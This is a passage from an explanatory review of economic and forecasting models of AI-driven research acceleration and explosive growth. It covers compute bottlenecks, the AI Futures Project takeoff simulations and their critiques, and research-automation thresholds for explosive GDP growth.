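Lacking better evidence, both sides first relied on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the rest of the economy. These suggest a ρ of between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from just under 2 to about 100. One much-discussed estimate, by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, comes from manufacturing plants. It is unclear how well such estimates apply to AI research, because a factory worker without a machine may be able to do almost nothing, while a researcher without enough chips can still think harder about which experiment to run.

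### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the research elasticity from data on AI companies. They first derived the condition for an explosion at each possible value. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion happens when r exceeds 1, as in Forethought's simple model. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If it is below 1, φ must be negative, meaning that improvements become easier to find as software gets better. They find a negative φ fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

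Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, and the elasticity measures how much more:

log(compute per employee) = elasticity × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company raises compute per employee about threefold and spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. With an elasticity of 2, it raises compute per employee a hundredfold and spends a much larger share of its budget on compute.

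The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes 25 company-years, though the paper reports 27 observations. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

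The baseline version has two inputs, labour and computing power, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, researchers and chips substitute easily for each other, and a software intelligence explosion is possible. The alternative version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. As models grow, each of these experiments needs more chips. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

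The results conflict because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their money on operations as the price fell, which is what they would do if chips could easily replace people. But when the price is measured per experiment, that growing share went to an input whose price was rising, as it would if companies couldn't easily replace the input.

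Whitfill and Wu at first preferred the frontier-experiments version. They reasoned that if the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but it changed a great deal. This counts against the baseline but does little to support the alternative, since both could be wrong. In the paper, they give arguments for both versions without choosing one.

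The frontier-experiments estimate looks the weaker of the two. Research compute is always one third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, once as a control and once inside compute per employee. It cancels out, leaving only the relationship between headcount and chip prices for a given size of training run. The result of −0.10 therefore means that headcount hardly varied with chip prices, which is little evidence of whether researchers can replace experiments. Much of the regression's fit, which accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data, comes from having the same variable on both sides.

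The baseline also has problems. AI companies greatly scaled up their training runs during a decade in which chips got cheaper, but they may have had many reasons other than price. The figures for research compute are also far too low. The compute listed for OpenAI in 2024 would have cost about $30 million, whereas the company reportedly spent about $1 billion. A constant error would not affect the estimate, but one that grew over time would. Companies also may not have minimised costs in the way the method requires. Anthropic obtained some of its computing power through a partnership with Amazon, and pay at these companies consists largely of shares whose value has multiplied.

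Whitfill and Wu widen their margins of error to allow for unreliable data, but each estimate is still more than two standard errors from 1, one above and one below. The result therefore depends far more on the choice between the two versions than on noise in the data, and 27 observations from four companies are not enough to determine which version is correct.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

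Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more automated researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, both double. Eth and Davidson had made the point in their paper, noting that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. In the formula above, compute and labour then grow together, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other and the ceiling disappears. The condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1, whatever the research elasticity.

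This reply works if the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates, but they may not. Automated researchers mostly use finished models, while experiments mostly involve training, so a technique that reduces the compute needed for one may do little for the other. If the inputs are hard to substitute, the one that improves more slowly limits overall progress, and the explosion continues only if both kinds of efficiency have high enough returns.

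If a company uses every improvement in software to train a more powerful model, its frontier experiments need more computation at the same rate, so it can't run any more of them than before. Davidson answers that a company could stop making its models more powerful for a while and use the improvements to train models of the same ability with less and less computation. That seems right for efficiency, but it delays the gains in ability that make an explosion important. It would also fail for improvements whose value is only visible at full scale.

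He also expects better researchers to need fewer experiments. The estimates treat all labour as identical, so an automated researcher that thinks ten times faster, or has much better judgement about which idea to test, counts only as extra staff. AI companies have never been able to buy such labour, so their past spending is a poor guide to how far it could replace chips. This gap in the evidence could also hurt Davidson's case, because the elasticity may fall as researchers become more plentiful, and an explosion could then start but die out.

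*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later contribution, gives a lower estimate of r, using figures for AI companies instead of whole research fields. In these figures, software improves about threefold a year, while research compute grows nearly fourfold and research labour a little over twofold. With a weight of two thirds on compute, these rates imply that each doubling of all research inputs yields slightly less than one doubling of software. If only labour can grow, the returns fall to a third of that, or about 0.3.

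Davidson's argument that experiments will need less compute as software improves must also apply to the past. Researchers in the data therefore had more effective compute than the number of chips suggests, and they achieved less with each unit of it. Recalculating on that basis gives an r of about 0.6, so the argument removes the ceiling but leaves r below 1. With these growth rates, r would exceed 1 only if compute's weight were less than about a sixth.

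Averages of past growth may miss recent accelerations, such as the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, so the lower estimate is not decisive either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests that would produce better data. A company could randomly assign different computing budgets to its research teams and compare their results, which would separate the effects of chips and researchers. It could also measure how much software progress comes from better data and check how well findings from small experiments apply to large models. Only AI companies could run most of these tests at the relevant scale, but outsiders can measure parts of the feedback, as METR's economists did in 2026.

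## The AI Futures Project's simulation of automated AI research

Forethought's software models begin once AI does all the work of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project also simulates the years before that, when AI takes over a growing part of the work inside the leading AI company. Its model has no households, prices or production outside AI research. It therefore estimates milestone dates and the speed of progress, but not GDP growth.

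### The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*

Several supporting forecasts accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of them, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing at that point. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher.

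For each later milestone, the AI Futures Project estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, and how many times faster software would improve with AI's help. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly the calendar time.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (15 per cent chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
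| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

Research that would take humans four years takes ten months at 5 times normal speed and two months at 25 times. The simulation raises the speed gradually and gives a median of about four months.

Most of these values are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They separately estimated the gains from moving chips to the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, wasting fewer runs and designing richer tests. The product of these gains was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher.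 They rejected that figure as too high, and they admit that this is also a reason to doubt the 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland took the figure of 25 from surveys instead. One calculation starts from informal polls, which they adjusted to assume that a researcher with a tenth of the usual computing power would work at 40 per cent of normal speed. With a thirtieth, the researcher would work at about 22 per cent. Researchers who think 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, so they would progress about 7 times faster overall. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher, and reduced the result because copies share blind spots. The 2.5 comes from eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

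The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns to research. If it takes ten years of research to automate the median researcher and five more to match the best one, total research grows by a factor of 1.5. Closing the next gap takes twice as many doublings, so total research must grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34. If going from the median to the best researcher took ten years instead of five, closing the next gap would take 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

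### titotal's critique of the starting date

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used a separate model, which supported the idea that a superhuman coder could arrive by 2027. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete at a given success rate (here 80 per cent). Each forecaster guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need, then calculated when AI would reach it.

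The forecasters gave roughly 40 per cent of the probability to a curve on which the horizon starts at 15 minutes, first doubles in 4.5 months, and takes 10 per cent less time for each further doubling. In June 2025 a blogger and computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula, which the forecast had not printed. With time t in months, it comes to approximately

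horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent by which each later doubling time shrinks, so it would be the same if AI could do only a nanosecond of work today. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

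The curve also makes the forecasters' other judgements matter much less. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks was enough, an 80-fold difference at 2,000 working hours a year. The curve covers that difference in about eight months, whereas a steady 4.5-month doubling would take more than two years.

titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They fitted about equally well, yet by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The model also added a speed-up from AI's help with research on top of every curve, so even its "exponential" version accelerated. Run backwards, this speed-up implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30 per cent.

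For the second method, the authors showed a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code used dates they had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model.

Lifland replied the same day for himself and Kokotajlo. They conceded that the graph did not represent the model, withdrew one argument for acceleration and awarded titotal $500. They kept the accelerating curve because they thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Without the accelerating curve, they said, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would fall considerably but stay above 10 per cent. They called their model the "least bad" one available. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a longer reply published months later, they still disagreed with most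 of the criticisms.

Their reason for expecting some acceleration is plausible, but it does not explain why each doubling should be 10 per cent shorter. The date is very sensitive to that number. At 5 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45, which moves the date from late 2028 to mid-2032. Lifland already revised the model in May 2025 to treat the 10 per cent as uncertain, among other changes. The revised medians were 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

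### Coding, then research taste, then self-improvement

In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with a single simulation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, combine labour and computing power in two steps:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, as before, and β corresponds to φ in Forethought's models. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Throughput is the number of experiments the company completes, and it depends on coding labour (human or AI) and on the chips available for experiments. Better software raises effective compute, which determines how well AI can code and how good its research taste is.

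The first stage ends with an automated coder, AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs. They extrapolate against effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in chip purchases delays the automated coder and AI's help with research brings it forward.

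As coding labor becomes more abundant, the supply of chips limits experiments, and additional coders add less and less. Progress in the second stage therefore depends mostly on research taste. The model measures AI's taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. This score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and the value of each experiment grows exponentially with the score. AI replaces the researchers it outperforms. At first these are only the weakest, so the company's average taste improves slowly, then much faster once AI is better than most of the staff. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.

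Two estimates determine how long this takes. The first is that the best researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median one, according to the project's 2026 medians. The second is how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the project inferred from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

In the third stage, AI improves itself. If chips are fixed and taste rises with software efficiency S as S^k, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(k − β), so better taste alone is enough to accelerate progress when k exceeds β. Forethought's condition for a software intelligence explosion has the same form, but relies on more AI copies rather than better judgement. In the median case the condition fails, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in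 38 per cent of simulations. In only 17 per cent do they speed up as much as in the 2025 takeoff forecast, where each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the last.

Because computing power keeps growing in the new model, progress continues even when this loop fades. In some runs, AI reaches superintelligence within months of full research automation, while in others progress stops accelerating until the company has more chips.

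With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about two of the five years to a smaller estimated effect of AI's help with research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns, which Davidson's 2023 model had included, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. They attribute another year to counting chips for experiments as an input, one to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and one to other revised estimates.

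### What the simulation leaves out

The company's computing power and human headcount follow projections fixed in advance, so unlike in Davidson's model or GATE, its chip purchases do not depend on how close its AI is to automating research.

The simulation also leaves out AI that designs chips, builds chip factories or automates the rest of the economy. Lifland thinks this matters for slow takeoffs, where there is time to build things. It is one of the main reasons he puts the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60 per cent, compared with the model's 43. The model doesn't represent training data separately either, and in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland expects that modelling data separately would delay the automated coder somewhat.

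Some of the simulation's omissions make takeoff too fast. Until August 2026 it applied better algorithms immediately, without counting the time needed to train a new AI system with them. Adding this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, suspects it leaves out other such delays and imposes a six-month minimum on takeoff in a quarter of his simulations.

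The milestones for general ability are rougher than those for research. The model uses AI's research skills to estimate when AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and does not simulate how AI would learn law or engineering.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted evidence besides time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternative ways to set the effective compute requirement. The group most trusts coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

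In a simplified version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the automated coder arrives in the simulation in 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04, and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

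The doubling time has weaker support. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues adjust this to a doubling time of 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. But part of the rise may come from a change in method, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months partly reflects the views of colleagues who think progress is slower.

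Lifland and colleagues use revenue as a measure of what AI can do. They relate the annual revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but they expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold as the current rate. They then guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

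In the model, this revenue doesn't pay for chips. The relation between AI ability and revenue also leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers, both of which affect revenue even when ability stays the same. A cruder calculation in the December 2025 post extended AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion at 4.1-fold growth a year, which reaches $100 trillion, close to world output, around the end of 2031.

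### The 2026 forecasts and the authors' grading

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast earlier by a similar amount. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Halstead's own probabilities in that update were 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, both lower than the model's output, which he thought too confident. All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

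Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share projections of computing power and staff. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs.

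Lifland and colleagues also compared events with *AI 2027*, and in August 2026 they judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. This pace is an average, and the speed-up of AI research from AI itself lagged far behind the other measures. They attributed the lag partly to having overestimated that speed-up at the scenario's start. Because the speed-up drives the scenario's takeoff, its lag matters more than a good match on revenue or test scores. They also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that their largest error had been on a survey measure of public attention to AI.

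## A growth model written by forecasters and academic economists together

The AI Futures Project's simulation and Forethought's software models show how AI research might speed up, but neither gives a figure for GDP. Tom Davidson of Forethought and three academic economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, add the rest of the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They derive a condition for explosive growth, in the theorists' sense of growth whose rate keeps rising. In their simple simulation, output goes to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

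The project began as a talk in April 2025. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) presented the condition with rough numbers, but no simulation or date. In January 2026 they circulated a full paper, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), in which they generalised the theory to any number of research sectors and calculated how much work AI would have to take over. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the later version, with the simulation and a result on bottlenecks, as a working paper in May.

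The answer to the talk's question hardly changed in the later versions. With the central values, automating all software research brings the economy almost exactly to the threshold, and a little automation elsewhere pushes it over. Trammell and Korinek likewise found in their survey that automated research might not transform growth by itself. The later versions mainly add claims about timing and a reply to an objection that the talk had set aside.

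### From one research sector to two

With one sector, the model is nearly the same as Forethought's software model, except that AI may do only part of the research. Research input is then

people^(1 − f) × (chips × S)^f

where f is the share of research tasks that AI does and S is software efficiency. If f is 0.5, doubling software efficiency raises research input by only 41 per cent. Growth accelerates if f × r is above 1, where r is the returns to software research. When AI does everything, f is 1 and the condition becomes Forethought's.

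The second sector is research into better chips. The two sectors help each other because AI labour depends on both. Better chips let a company run more automated researchers for the same money, some of those researchers improve software, and better software provides more labour for chip research. Davidson and his co-authors cite AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that has helped lay out every generation of Google's AI chips since 2020. They call sectors that help each other like this an innovation network.

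Suppose AI does 15 per cent of the research tasks in both sectors, and r is 1 for software and 5 for hardware, as in the January paper. The table shows how many percentage points one extra point of growth in the column's sector eventually adds to growth in the row's sector.

| | Software grows 1 point faster | Hardware grows 1 point faster |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on software growth | 0 | 0.18 |
| Effect on hardware growth | 3 | 0 |

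If researchers never duplicate one another's work, each entry outside the diagonal is f / (1/r − f). For software this is 0.15 / (1 − 0.15), and for hardware 0.15 / (0.2 − 0.15). The diagonal is zero because the formula already includes each sector's effect on itself.

One extra point of software growth adds 3 points to hardware growth, which add about 0.53 points to software growth. The next round adds 0.28 points, and each later round adds less. In total, software growth rises by about 2.1 points. Research by people keeps both sectors growing at a steady rate, and the feedback raises that rate without making growth accelerate.

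If AI does 17 per cent of the tasks instead, the two entries become 0.20 and 5.7, and their product is 1.16. Each round is now larger than the last, so no steady growth rate exists and growth explodes. Two percentage points make this difference because hardware research is already close to sustaining its own growth. For hardware alone, f × r is 0.75 at 15 per cent and 0.85 at 17 per cent.

Each additional sector adds a row and a column to the table. Growth explodes if the table's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of feedback multiplies growth once the pattern across sectors has settled. In the two-sector table, it is the square root of the product, so it exceeds 1 exactly when the product does.

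If the sectors affect each other only through AI labour, each sector's r is multiplied by the share of its research that AI does, and the results are added. Growth explodes if the total is above 1. In the example, 15 per cent automation gives 0.15 × (1 + 5), or 0.9, and 17 per cent gives 1.02. This is why Forethought could add up the r values of its loops.

### When output pays for research

The feedback described so far is technological, and it works even if spending on AI never rises. Davidson and his co-authors distinguish it from an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output, companies use some of the extra output to buy chips, and the chips run more AI workers. Human labour has had no such loop since the demographic transition.

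The economic loop matters for AI research because the research has become expensive. The paper estimates that the cost of building a frontier AI model rises roughly tenfold every two years. At that pace, a single model would cost more than 1 per cent of American GDP in 2028. The paper argues that such growth is unlikely to continue unless AI itself increases the resources available to pay for it.

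With both loops, growth explodes if

f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + (r_A / α) × f_A > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research, and A for all other research, which raises total factor productivity. α is labour's share of income, about 0.6. Dividing by α accounts for the extra capital that firms build when productivity rises, so a 1 per cent rise in productivity eventually raises output by about 1.7 per cent.

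The sum largely separates the two loops. Only the software and hardware terms count when spending on AI is fixed, and the other two are added when output can buy more AI. Automating all production and nothing else brings the sum to exactly 1, which corresponds to the constant returns in Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument.

### A threshold of 13 per cent

The paper takes r for hardware and for general research from Bloom and colleagues, who estimated them at 5 and 0.32. For software it uses estimates of 0.83 from computer chess and about 1.3 from other programs, and rounds them to 1. The condition becomes

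f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A > 1

The table shows what share of tasks AI would have to automate if that share were the same in every sector listed. The paper calculates the share that doubles long-run growth only for cases in which AI also produces goods and services.

| Sectors that AI partly automates | Share that doubles long-run growth | Share that makes growth explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | – | About 100 per cent |
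| Hardware research | – | 20 per cent |
| Software and hardware research | – | 17 per cent |
| Software research and production | 16 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Software research, hardware research and production | 11 per cent | 14 per cent |
| All four sectors | 8 per cent | 13 per cent |

In the model, long-run growth rises slowly at first as more tasks are automated, then very quickly. Automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the growth rate, automating 12 per cent raises it to about nine times the original, and above 13 per cent there is no steady rate. The economy would approach these rates over time, perhaps over decades, so crossing the 13 per cent threshold would not immediately show up in GDP figures.

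The 13 per cent figure depends mostly on hardware. If AI automated everything except hardware research, the threshold would be about 40 per cent, and if the model had only one general research sector, it would be about 65 per cent. The r of 5 comes from decades of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The paper acknowledges that this pace may not last, because the smallest transistors are near physical limits. With an r of 3, which Forethought used in its note on chip technology, the threshold rises to 18 per cent.

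Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in their column for a general audience, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating a hardware research task does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final production. The formula gives a ratio of five. Ten is roughly the ratio for a hardware research task compared with a general research task, as the January paper correctly states.

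Fixed resources such as land matter much less in this model than in the debate over Erdil and Besiroglu's review. Giving a fixed input a 10 per cent weight in production raises the threshold only from 13 to 14 per cent. The fixed input slows the production of goods but does not directly slow software or hardware research, where most of the feedback occurs.

### What a singularity in six years means

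A singularity is a date at which a quantity in an equation reaches infinity. Exponential growth never gets there, however fast it is. Growth has to speed up as the quantity gets larger, as in this equation for a quantity x that starts at 1:

growth rate of x = g × x^ε

If ε, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, is above 0, x becomes infinite after 1 / (g × ε) years, where g is the starting annual growth rate. This takes 333 years if g is 3 per cent and ε is 0.1, but five years if g is 100 per cent and ε is 0.2. The paper does not predict infinite output. It treats the threshold as the start of a temporary period of accelerating growth, which would end when some limit outside the model took effect.

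In the simulation's scenario, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere. With the January paper's values, the sum is 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33. Software research contributes 1, which is the threshold, and the 5 per cent elsewhere contributes the other 0.33, mostly through hardware. When r is 1, software progress speeds up only if companies get more or better chips, which the automation elsewhere helps to provide.

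The conclusion is therefore sensitive to r for software. At 0.83, the estimate from chess, the sum is 1.15 and the singularity would come later. If r is below about 0.67, there is no singularity. The growth rates of AI companies' research inputs, adjusted for cheaper experiments, implied an r of about 0.6, and Davidson and Houlden's range for r started at 0.4. The scenario also requires AI to do nearly all software research. If AI did two thirds of it, the sum would be just under 1.

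The early date also reflects how fast AI is already improving. In the column, Davidson and his co-authors note that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and they cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A model that starts from these rates can reach infinity in years, far sooner than one that starts from ordinary GDP growth. In the January version's equations, companies can also buy chips at the normal price however quickly they expand, with no delay for building factories. Adjustment costs like GATE's would slow the economic loop and postpone the singularity.

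The model takes the amount of automation as given, so the six years are not a forecast from today. The column calls the result an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" and warns that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to diverge. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), a University of Virginia profile of Korinek, puts a growth explosion within three years of full automation of AI research. This shorter time would require different inputs from those in the working paper's abstract.

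### Bottlenecks and the pace of automation

The figures above assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. With a lower elasticity, the feedback weakens as AI becomes more abundant. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of tasks, the elasticity is one half, and AI and people start out doing the same amount of work on each task. A 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises effective labour by 0.2 per cent at first, by about 0.024 per cent once AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks, and by about 0.0025 per cent once it does a hundred times as much. The condition for explosive growth depends on the size of this response, so an economy that starts above the threshold can fall below it.

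The column calls this effect "endogenous dampening" and describes such bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. The May version adds that AI can still keep the feedback strong by taking over new tasks quickly enough. In the example, even if people moved freely to the remaining tasks, keeping the response at 0.2 per cent would require AI to do about 57 per cent of tasks by the time it did ten times as much on each one, and about 84 per cent by the time it did a hundred times as much.

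This answer is mathematically correct, but it weakens the claim that modest automation is enough. With bottlenecks, automating a fixed 5 per cent of tasks outside software research would contribute less and less. The explosion would depend on how fast AI could take over the hardest tasks, and the model doesn't estimate that speed. The 13 per cent threshold applies only when there are no bottlenecks.

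The model's only research input is labour, human or artificial, so it also does not address the dispute over chips for experiments. The talk's slides include Davidson's reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need.

### Other omissions and the reception

The January paper describes GATE as richer but too complicated to show what each feedback loop contributes. The simpler model can show this because it leaves out much of GATE. It has no training runs, so computing power only runs existing AI, and better software takes effect immediately. Each sector receives a fixed share of labour and chips, and the saving rate is constant. The paper argues that a changing saving rate would not prevent explosive growth unless saving fell to zero, which is unlikely when returns on investment keep rising. Saving would still affect when the explosion happened.

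Like GATE, the model has no competing companies and does not represent robots separately. According to the January paper, AI might design and test chips well before it could carry out the physical experiments that chip research needs. The need for human experimenters could then limit hardware progress, the source of most of the model's feedback.

The estimates of r come from research by people. Automated researchers might do better, because their number can grow without lowering their average quality, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. The estimate for general research may be too high, because it includes progress from software and hardware, which the model counts separately.

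One question in the talk was why automating agriculture had not set off a growth explosion, since tractors produce more food, which can support more people, who can build better tractors. One answer in the slides is that perhaps it did put the economy on such a path, since the condition for an explosion doesn't determine how long it takes. Other suggested answers are that diminishing returns were stronger in agriculture than in software and hardware, or that other limits intervened. The first answer makes the theory hard to test. If centuries of ordinary growth can count as the early part of an explosion, knowing that the economy has crossed the threshold is little help in predicting the next few decades.

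Economists had made the main counter-argument before the working paper appeared. Jones and Tonetti use a task model in which bottlenecks delay the gains from automation, and the column cites their work for the dampening effect. Both sides accept that the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from abundant AI, but they disagree about how quickly those tasks will disappear. Later papers, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cite the model.

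Korinek has since worked with Jones on a different model at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In one scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year. That is half the usual 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth, despite far more automation than the 13 per cent in the earlier paper. The two results are compatible because the new model stops in 2030 and accelerating growth can start slowly. Even 15 per cent is more than many economists expect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years.

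## The METR economists' models of AI speeding up AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what an AI company would have to measure to know whether its AI is speeding up AI research enough to keep the speed-up going. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors instead choose how much work AI does and calculate the effects. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, and Parker Whitfill are economists at METR. Their seven co-authors, including Halperin, work at universities, and all nine belong to the Elasticity Institute, a research group that METR supports. The paper first came out in July 2026, and the figures below come from the 15 September version.

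In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only for AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the second definition and adds "We are not there yet". The economists prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. AI could do all the research without meeting this condition, as in Forethought's models.

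### From one feedback loop to several

The first model applies semi-endogenous growth theory to the efficiency of training algorithms. The compute needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Only people do research in this model, and the only feedback is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the amount of improvement the same staff make each year by more than 1 per cent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 per cent.

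The baseline model adds AI ability, which depends on algorithms and training compute, and lets AI help with the research. Better algorithms make better AI, which finds better algorithms. The strength of this core feedback loop is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly adds 0.4 per cent to the next year's improvements and also raises AI ability by 1 per cent, which adds another 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows if staff and chips stay fixed. If the contribution through AI rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up even with staff and chips fixed.

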